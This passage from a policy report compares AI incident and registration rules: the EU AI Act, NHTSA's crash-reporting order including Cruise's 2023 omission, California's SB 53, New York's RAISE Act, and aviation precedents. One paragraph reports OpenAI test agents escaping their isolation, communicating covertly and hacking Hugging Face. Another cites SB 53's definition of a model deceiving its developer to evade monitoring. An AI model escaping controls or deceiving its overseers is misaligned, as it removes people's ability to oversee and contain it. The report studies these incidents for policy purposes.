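- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves work that a person has already finished.
- It detects departures from earlier decisions and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
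- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. A program that converts CVs into a standard format probably does, but one that ranks applicants almost certainly doesn't, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, for example by predicting their performance at work. This is a firmer limit than New York's, since an employer can't escape it by giving the score slightly less weight. But a system's status under the Act depends on its intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions and sales material, so a provider could describe a tool as preparatory even if its customers rely on it to reject people.

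An exempted system does not have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, but the provider must document the reasons for the exemption and register the system in the database. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this duty to register. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU restored the duty, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

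The amendment shortened the form by no longer requiring providers to list the countries where they offer the system or, more importantly, to summarise why they consider it exempt. They still have to name the condition they rely on, so a reader might learn that a hiring tool performs "a narrow procedural task", but not why its provider thinks so. National authorities can demand the full reasoning and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the requirements, but journalists and applicants can do neither.

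### When the EU duties start

The amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Article 49 doesn't require providers to register those products in this database.

The amendment did not postpone the fifth section of the chapter, which contains Article 49, so the duty to register has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 6, which defines high-risk systems and contains the exemption, is in the first section and does not apply until December 2027. Until then, providers have no definition in force for deciding which systems to register or exempt, so the duty probably has little or no practical effect. The Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying systems as high-risk,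 according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules begin to apply, the rules will cover it only once its design changes significantly, even if the provider keeps selling copies. This gives a vendor a reason to launch a hiring tool in November 2027 rather than a month later. How long the tool stays out of the database will depend on which software updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

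### Who decides whether the law applies

| | New York City | China (generative AI) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who discloses | Employer | Company offering the service | Provider, and public deployers |
| Who decides whether the duty applies | Employer | Company at first, but the regulator can easily check | Provider |
| What is visible if the company claims an exemption | Usually nothing | A live product without a number | A database entry, if the company relies on Article 6(3) |
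| Main consequence of wrongly staying out | A daily fine | Loss of permission to operate | A fine and the full high-risk requirements |

All three systems let the company make the first judgement, which is hard to avoid when the regulator doesn't know what software companies use, but they differ in how an inspector can check it. A New York inspector who doubts an exemption first has to discover that the employer uses a tool. An EU inspector will be able to list every hiring tool whose provider has claimed an exemption, choose twenty, and ask for the documents. In this respect an exemption entry works like a nil return, or like the American inventory's label for uses an agency has judged not to be high-impact.

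Under the EU's rules, however, a provider has to register an exemption only if it accepts that its system falls under one of the uses in Annex III. If it decides that its "workforce insights" software has nothing to do with hiring or managing staff, it registers nothing, and the inspector is in the same position as the one in New York. Before the rules apply, nobody can know how many providers will do this, and afterwards the database alone won't show it.

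## Crash reports for automated vehicles in the United States

The United States has the longest-running national register of incidents involving AI in everyday use. Since the summer of 2021, companies have had to report certain crashes of vehicles that drive themselves or help the driver to steer and brake. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, introduced this requirement in its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, so it is easier to check than most harm caused by AI.

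### Who reports, and which crashes

The order applies only to the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. They include carmakers, developers of driving software and operators of driverless fleets, so the order covers both providers and deployers. Car owners don't have to report anything. Because NHTSA draws up the list, a company can't decide for itself that it is exempt, as employers in New York can.

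Companies have to report more crashes for automated driving than for driver assistance, because with automated driving the software is in charge. Driver assistance, such as Ford's BlueCruise, can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human must watch the road throughout. Automated driving, as in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving in at least some conditions.

In both cases, a crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Otherwise a company could leave out a crash in which the software handed control back to the driver two seconds before impact.

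NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current rules. It took effect on 16 June 2025 and replaced the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023). The deadlines for reporting serious crashes run from the day the company learns of the crash.

| Event | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | 1 day | 5 days |
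| Airbag deployment only | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away only | 5 days | 5 days for automated driving, no report for driver assistance |
| Lesser damage, automated driving | Monthly report | Monthly report, unless another vehicle hit the automated one and the damage is $1,000 or less |
| No crash that month | Nil return | Nothing |

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

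NHTSA dropped the smallest collisions because they rarely reveal a defect. That is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but it means that crash counts from before and after the change in June 2025 are not comparable. A fleet whose cars other drivers often bump into will report fewer crashes after that date even if its driving has not changed. Ending the nil returns also removed a useful check on companies that file nothing. In its statement *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that the new version did little about underreporting.

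In May 2026, after considering 14 public comments, NHTSA decided to leave the order unchanged. The order expires three years after the April 2025 amendment unless the agency renews it. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* reported that a proposal to make the order permanent was due in November 2025, but the agency was still planning one in May 2026.

### Companies that know about more crashes report more

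A company has to report only the crashes it knows about. A robotaxi operator usually knows at once, because its cars constantly send back data. A carmaker may never find out that a customer crashed with driver assistance switched on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, warns that a company with better telemetry (data sent wirelessly from its vehicles) may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

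A carmaker can take weeks to learn of a fatal crash involving one of its automated vehicles. In two crashes in 2024, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, Ford Mustangs in hands-free mode hit stationary cars at over 70 miles an hour, killing three people in total. Ford learned of the first crash two weeks later from a social media post, according to Consumer Reports (2026). It learned of the second after a month, when investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal body, contacted the company.

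In the Philadelphia crash, the car's emergency system had started an automatic call two seconds after the impact, with a message that the airbags had deployed. But the programs Ford used to evaluate its hands-free system did not send airbag data to the company. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford filed 35 reports on driver assistance, according to the NTSB. Drivers or their representatives were the source for 16 of them, and telemetry for only two. Tesla, which collects far more data from its cars, accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes in the first figures NHTSA published, in June 2022. Tesla also had many more cars with driver assistance on the road, so these counts are almost no evidence of whose system was safer.

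NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concluded that the register probably misses some driver-assistance crashes, and recommended that NHTSA require carmakers to fit new cars with telemetry that alerts them to reportable ones. Consumer Reports wanted any company technically able to monitor its vehicles to be required to identify crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of what a company knows, noting that it already covers information from any source and in any form. That definition covers a company that ignores a complaint, but a company that never collects crash data still has nothing to report. The rule therefore penalises companies that do collect it, as in economic models where sellers prefer not to test their products.

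Companies with good telemetry can still report crashes late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had filed many of its crash reports months late. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

### Duplicates and withheld narratives

Reports outnumber crashes because a company may file an update when it learns more, and two companies may report the same collision if they have different information. NHTSA adds an identifier to link these reports, but the match can fail if a company omits or mistypes the vehicle identification number. The 2025 amendment reduced duplication by generally requiring only one of the companies involved to report.

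Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. They must justify each request and mark the exact words in the narrative that they want withheld. NHTSA withholds the information until its chief counsel decides.

The software version and the narrative are among the most useful fields in a crash report. An outsider needs the software version to tell whether a crash happened before or after an update that was supposed to prevent it. A report without a narrative may show that a car hit a cyclist but not which of them had moved into the other's path. Tesla withheld the narratives of its first robotaxi crashes in 2025. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details may be trade secrets but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should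 rarely be confidential.

### More crashes but a lower rate

The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far they drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance, therefore combined the register with mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. It counted 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. The rate is

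648 ÷ 116 = 5.6 crashes per million miles

Suppose a smaller rival reported 12 crashes over 1 million miles in the same period. Waymo would have 54 times as many crashes in the register but less than half the crash rate, 5.6 per million miles against 12.

Mileage also helps readers judge how much of a crash rate could be due to chance. If the rival had reported 3 crashes over 250,000 miles, its rate would still be 12 per million miles. But the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2.5 to 35, which is too wide to tell which company had the safer cars.

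The same thing happens within Waymo's own figures:

| City | Reported crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 |

Austin has the fewest crashes but the highest crash rate, probably partly because of how the paper estimated each city's miles. The paper divided the miles between cities in proportion to the total miles Waymo had driven in each up to the end of 2025. Waymo opened its Austin service to the public only in March 2025, so Austin's share of recent miles was probably larger than this estimate, and its true crash rate lower. The estimated rate for Phoenix, where Waymo has operated for much longer, is likely too low.

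Still, a company that operated only in Phoenix could look much safer than one that operated only in San Francisco, even if they used the same software. A fair comparison needs mileage by city, and preferably by type of road. It also needs data on who hit whom, since other drivers may have been at fault in many of the 648 crashes.

In its May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the crash-reporting order unchanged and refused to add mileage to the required data. It called the order an early-warning mechanism, not a way to compare companies, and said it could request mileage during an investigation. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) similarly distinguishes monitoring incidents from comparing systems, which requires additional data. NHTSA is right that one alarming crash can justify an investigation without mileage. But it also needs to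 know whether a company's tenth similar crash reflects a worsening problem or a growing fleet.

The agency also objects that reporting mileage would add to companies' burden. This objection is weak for robotaxis, because a company that operates a fleet knows how far its vehicles drive. NHTSA estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order. If each of the 67 companies it expects to report automated-driving crashes spent an hour a month on mileage, that would add 804 hours, or about 4 per cent. Carmakers would find it much harder to work out how far their customers drive with assistance switched on.

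### What Cruise left out in October 2023

The most serious known omission from the register concerned Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi braked but still ran her over, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

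Under the version of the order then in force, Cruise had one day to report. Its report described the collision but left out the dragging, which staff already knew about. An update ten days later also left it out. The company also told journalists that its car had braked hard to reduce the impact, and showed some of them a video that ended before the dragging.

Cruise met several regulators on 3 October. According to a report it later commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the company meant to inform them by showing the full video. Staff did not mention the dragging aloud, and a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. It learned of the rest from another government agency, and received the full video on 13 October after asking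 for it. The omission therefore came to light because two agencies compared what they knew, and the public register would not have revealed it.

The consequences came from several directions:

- **Permits.** On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver, citing both the danger to the public and the misleading account. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later.
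- **Recall.** In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay put after a similar collision.
- **Civil penalties.** The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024. That September, the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports.
- **Criminal case.** In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps to agreed conditions for three years.

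Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company dismissed nine other senior staff and about a quarter of its workforce. It also settled with the injured woman. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. General Motors cited the cost and growing competition, so the omission was probably only one of the reasons.

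The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for such a company. Losing the permits did far more damage, so in the omission formula the permits mattered more than the fines. But the written duty to report made a difference to the criminal case. Quinn Emanuel had blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators. It is hard to prosecute a company for saying too little while showing a video, but a false answer on a compulsory form gave prosecutors a specific document and a date.

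As part of Cruise's punishment, NHTSA's settlement also required the company to report how many vehicles it operated and how many miles they drove. The agency later declined to require this exposure data from other companies.

### California counted miles but not comparable events

From the mid-2010s, California required companies testing automated vehicles there to report collisions within ten days. They also had to report the miles they drove and every "disengagement", which is when the test driver takes over, or the system switches itself off, because of a failure or a safety risk.

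Companies had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. If a test driver braked because a cyclist wobbled, one company might count the takeover, while another might leave it out after a simulation showed that the car would have stopped anyway. Apple's report for 2018 shows how much this choice mattered. Its cars had a disengagement about every 1.1 miles by one count, but by another, which Apple applied to the later part of the period, they had only one "important" disengagement in roughly 2,000 miles.

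California had the exposure data that the federal register lacks, but disengagements were not comparable between companies. Crashes are much easier to verify, because the car and whatever it hit can be inspected. Disengagement reports also gave companies a reason to test on easy roads and to discourage cautious test drivers from taking over. The reports did not cover commercial robotaxis, which have no test driver.

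In April 2025, the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of system failures, hard braking and vehicles that stop and block traffic, along with mileage. Sensors can record hard braking, so companies would have less room for interpretation if they all use the same threshold.

### Changes that came from the register, and changes that came from recalls

NHTSA can open a defect investigation and require a company to recall unsafe vehicles. For driving software, a recall usually means an update. The agency had these powers for decades before the order, so a recall alone is not evidence that the register works.

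Some investigations began with reports in the register. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.4 million Teslas, citing four reports filed under the order. The reports described crashes in sun glare, fog or dust with Tesla's most advanced driver assistance switched on. In one crash, the car killed a pedestrian. An investigation of Waymo that began in May 2024 drew partly on such reports. A year later, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles after a series of low-speed collisions with gates and chains. Such collisions seldom make the news, so NHTSA might well have missed the pattern without the register. However, Waymo's duty to fix the defect came from recall law.

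In other cases the agency would probably have acted anyway. In August 2021, weeks after the order began, it started investigating Tesla's Autopilot over crashes with parked emergency vehicles, some of which dated back to 2018. That investigation led to a recall of about 2 million cars in December 2023. The register then helped NHTSA follow up on the recall, and reports of further crashes led it to open a new inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy was good enough.

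In Waymo's school bus case, regulators used the recall power with hardly any help from the register. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, but Waymo's cars drove past some of these stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin. Nobody was hit, so the order did not require a report. NHTSA investigated after the incidents became public, and Waymo recalled its software in December 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents known to the agency happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the fix. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the agency is now investigating whether the fix worked, in an inquiry that covers nearly 2,900 vehicles.

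The register also leaves out cases where cars get in the way of fire engines and ambulances without crashing. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of such interference, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Companies must report a robotaxi that dents a gate but not one that delays an ambulance by five minutes, even though the delay may do more harm. NHTSA has declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies.

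The order's own effect on research is clearer. Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work for Waymo, compared the company's reported crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Their peer-reviewed 2025 paper covers 56.7 million miles and reports 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. The researchers have an obvious interest in the result, but outsiders can check the crash count against the public register, and Waymo risks a penalty if it leaves crashes out. The estimates for human drivers are less certain because people often don't report minor collisions, so the results are more reliable for serious crashes than for minor ones.

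Studies without mileage data can show which kinds of crash are unusually common among automated vehicles, but not how often those vehicles crash. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones. They found that automated driving did better in most situations but worse at dawn and dusk and when turning. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) also compares the register with NHTSA's national sample of human drivers' crashes.

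Waymo probably published its mileage in response to the register too, since the recall power gave it no reason to. Without mileage, the company with the biggest fleet looks the most dangerous. By the end of 2025, Waymo had published a total of 170.7 million miles without a human driver. Grossman's theory predicts that its rivals would follow, because readers would otherwise assume the worst. But a company with a poor crash rate can still withhold its mileage, and if it has had few crashes, it may even look safe.

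It is much harder to tell whether the order has made the cars safer. It applied to all the leading companies from the start, so there is no obvious comparison group, and there are no consistent crash reports from before 2021. Robotaxi companies also had other strong reasons to avoid crashes, including the risk of losing their permits, as Cruise did.

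## Laws that require AI incidents to be reported

The American crash-reporting order covers only vehicles. California, New York and the European Union have passed broader laws that require companies to tell the authorities when AI causes serious harm. Most of the duties apply to AI providers. Under the California and New York laws, a hospital or bank does not have to report harm caused by a model unless it trained the model. In all three places, the reports go to officials, not the public.

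| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice |
| Who reports | Developers of the largest AI models | The same | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| What triggers a report | A "critical safety incident", usually one with deaths or injuries | The same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
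| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| Who sees it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The national market surveillance authority, which informs the European Commission |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | Mostly left to member states |

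Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### What counts as an incident in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of event:

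- Somebody gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon.
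- The developer loses control of the model, and somebody dies or is injured.
- The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Only the fourth can apply before anybody suffers harm. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the theft. The law's whistleblower protections use a wider definition that also counts damage to property.

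In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well a group of AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. Narayan (2026) reports in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that the agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

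That answer is understandable given the definition. A hack that injures nobody can't meet the first or third condition, and the damage was presumably far below a billion dollars. The fourth condition is closer to being met, because the agents did escape OpenAI's controls. But it also requires deception aimed at the developer and a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge both.

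This is a bad result for a law meant to give officials early warning, because serious failures that do little harm let them learn with the least damage. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, concludes that California still has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. OpenAI published its own account of the hack, and in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It may have changed its position because it has already had to explain such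 a failure in public and would like its competitors to have to do the same.

New York copied California's definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The clock starts as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

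### Registration and penalties

New York also requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to register. They must file a statement naming their owners and contacts, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the cost of supervision. The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a new unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Companies have until 1 January 2027 to register.

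Formally, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. But the penalty for ignoring this rule is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share of the costs. A year's fines come to $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The public list of registered companies may matter more, since it will at least show which companies have accepted that the law applies to them.

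In both states, smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but only large developers face a civil penalty for failing to do so. Even for large developers, $1 million is little compared with what a scandal or a delayed product launch might cost. *C* can therefore easily exceed *F* in the omission formula, as with New York City's hiring law.

California partly makes up for this by protecting employees who raise concerns. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing these risks if they warn the attorney general about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on its response. Detecting unreported incidents probably depends on these employees more than on anyone else, because an incident inside an AI company, unlike a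 car crash, leaves no wreckage for an inspector to find.

### The first official figures

California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, starting in January 2027. New York's first report is due from January 2028. Both states' reports will contain only anonymised totals.

Those totals will be hard to interpret. If California reports no incidents for 2026, it could mean that nothing serious happened, that something did but developers didn't report it, or that the definition excluded everything that happened, as it excluded the Hugging Face hack. Neither state asks for nil returns, which would help to distinguish these explanations. If California reports two incidents, readers won't know whether they came from one company or two, or whether the companies fixed the cause. Anonymity may not work well either, because so few companies train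 models of this size that a short description could identify one.

### A hospital's mistake, step by step

The EU AI Act covers far more organisations because it applies to AI for high-risk uses, including emergency triage, regardless of how much computing power went into it. Article 73 puts the main reporting duty on the provider, and Article 26(5) gives the deployer a supporting role.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to rank emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor. After an update, the tool gives too low a rank to elderly patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) because many of them have no fever. One such patient waits five hours and dies on 1 March 2028. On 4 March, the hospital's own review finds that the low ranking probably contributed to the death.

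1. The hospital must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the duty to report.
2. The provider must report to the authority as soon as it suspects that the tool contributed to the death. The final deadline is ten days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer became aware of the incident. If the hospital's knowledge counts, that is 14 March, even if the hospital's message sat unread for a week. An incomplete first report is allowed.
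3. The provider investigates and corrects the fault. Until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the tool in a way that could hide the cause.
4. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the European Commission.

The Act also counts harm that a system causes indirectly, so the provider isn't exempt just because a nurse made the final decision. A wrong ranking seems to qualify as a malfunction too. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form in September 2025, and the law firm Hunton notes that the draft's examples include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. Companies still complain that the definition is vague, and DLA Piper (2025) says the Act leaves many of its terms undefined or only loosely described. For example, it may be unclear to a hospital how much longer a patient has to wait before the harm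 counts as "serious".

It makes sense to tell the provider first, since only the provider can correct the tool for every customer. But reporting depends on the hospital noticing the problem. Suppose the tool ranks 400 sepsis patients a year and places 20 of them too low. Nurses spot 17 of these errors and move the patients up. The other three patients wait too long, and one dies. The hospital sees a single death among very sick people and could easily conclude that the patient would have died anyway.

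The 17 corrections are better evidence of a fault, but nobody has to report them as serious incidents because no patient came to harm. If 30 hospitals use the tool, there will be 510 such corrections a year. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) observes that the EU definition generally leaves out near misses, whereas mature high-risk industries collect them systematically. Automated monitoring by the provider would only partly fill this gap. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

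A hospital that blames the software may draw attention to its own understaffing, and a provider will be tempted to blame the staff. The hospital's duty to inform the authority as well as the provider is important because the provider could otherwise settle quietly with the hospital.

Many AI triage tools count as medical devices. For those, Article 73 limits the AI Act report to breaches of fundamental rights, and a death goes through the separate reporting system for medical devices. This avoids duplicate forms, but anyone counting AI incidents would have to search both systems.

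### What applies in Europe now

Like the duty to register in the EU database, Article 73 formally applies already, but the definition of high-risk AI and the deployer's duties in Article 26 don't apply to uses such as triage until December 2027.

The fines in the EU's AI Act are uneven. Deployers that breach Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, as can providers that have no procedure for reporting incidents. But this maximum doesn't cover breaches of Article 73, the duty to report, so member states set the fine for a provider that has a procedure but fails to report an incident.

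One EU duty has applied since August 2025. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines in the reporting form for these models, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights. California doesn't require a developer to report such a theft unless somebody is hurt. After the initial report to the AI Office, the provider sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

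### Should the public see the reports?

Public reports put pressure on companies but give them a reason to say as little as possible. Keeping reports confidential encourages candour, but it also lets a company advertise its compliance while nobody outside the government knows what it reported.

The omission formula shows why confidentiality can work. Suppose an incident would cost a company $5 million in bad publicity and $500,000 in dealings with the regulator. The fine for hiding it is $1 million and the chance of discovery is 60 per cent, so the expected penalty is $600,000. If reports are public, reporting costs $5.5 million and the company hides the incident. Confidentiality reduces the cost of reporting to $500,000, which makes it cheaper than the expected penalty for hiding the incident.

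But confidentiality doesn't give the company any more reason to prevent the incident, which used to cost it an expected $600,000 and now costs $500,000. The government learns more, but patients or customers are no safer unless the regulator uses that information to demand repairs.

California and New York exempt AI incident reports from their public records laws, so a journalist can't obtain them by request. California's lawmakers reasoned that publishing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a report that describes an unfixed security hole. It is a much weaker reason a year later, when the company has fixed the hole, but the exemptions have no end date.

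Officials may at least share the reports. Narayan proposes that New York share its reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Sharing could help expose omissions, as it did in the Cruise case.

### How aviation gets pilots to confess

People who favour confidential reporting usually cite aviation. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines.

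The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme in 1975 for pilots to report safety problems. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA, which has no power to punish them, collect the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then publishes the reports in a searchable database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

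The system therefore gives pilots something valuable in return for a report, and the public can still read what happened. Under California's law, by contrast, reporting does not protect a developer from penalties for breaking other parts of the law, and the public sees only a total.

Aviation also has a more public system, in which airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, and the board publishes its findings. Confidential reporting covers near misses that would otherwise stay hidden. Because crashes are investigated publicly, aviation is a poor precedent for keeping reports of deaths caused by AI secret.

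The comparison with aviation has limits. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly in the United States, so a report without a name is anonymous, but there are so few frontier AI developers that they would be easy to recognise. Pilots also have a personal interest in preventing crashes because they could die in one, whereas an AI company's managers don't share the danger to people such as hospital patients.

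Other industries have settled these questions in different ways. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim examine nine case studies from safety-critical industries. They separate several choices that people tend to lump together when arguing over secrecy, such as who receives a report, whether reporting is compulsory, whether the reporter stays anonymous, and what happens afterwards. A government could make reports of deaths compulsory and public while sending voluntary reports of near misses to a body that has no power to punish. Sidhu and colleagues list the purpose of the reports as one of the unsolved problems. A form meant to reveal causes needs far more technical detail than one meant only to flag cases for investigation.

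### Too many reports, and too many lawyers

One objection to wider reporting duties is that companies will report everything to be safe, making the serious cases harder to find. The Chamber (2023), a business association, made this argument about cybersecurity rules from the department that will now supervise AI developers in New York. It called the proposed reporting triggers unworkable and asked for a threshold based on how much an incident matters.

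The risk is real if officials have to read every report, as Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge, but it is hardly a problem with the present American laws, whose threshold is so high that an AI-run break-in at another company fell below it. Supporters of broader reporting reply that some harms, such as those from the triage tool, look trivial one at a time and become serious only in aggregate. To reduce the burden, each hospital could send the provider and the authority one number every three months, which would replace 510 separate reports of corrected rankings.

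Summary reporting can mislead people when the totals are hidden, as happened with medical devices in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration let some manufacturers report familiar malfunctions in bulk, outside its public database, which saved work. In 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers for 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports had gone into the hidden one. Surgeons who checked the public figures would have thought the staplers far more reliable than they were. The agency ended the programme that year and released the data.

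The other objection is that people who want to sue can use a report as evidence. The Chamber wanted legal protection for companies that could show they had complied with the rules. Neither California's law nor New York's bars courts from using the reports as evidence. A company's lawyers will probably advise it to write as little as the form allows, and both states ask only for "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

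In aviation, Congress barred lawyers from using the safety board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, but victims can still use the underlying evidence, such as the wreckage, the recordings and witnesses' testimony. A similar rule for AI would protect the company's report to the regulator and leave the patient's records and the tool's logs available to her family. The rule would have to be narrow, because if a company could protect any document by attaching it to an incident report, victims would be worse off than if the company had never reported the incident.

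### What the newspapers catch

Several groups without legal powers collect AI incidents, mainly from press reports. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository also accept submissions from the public. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which scans the news. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, so its scope is wider than that of any of the three laws.

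These databases can reveal a gap in the law, because they include events that no company had to report. They also publish names, which won't appear in the official totals. Sidhu and colleagues credit them with putting outside pressure on providers and catching incidents that providers' own monitoring misses.

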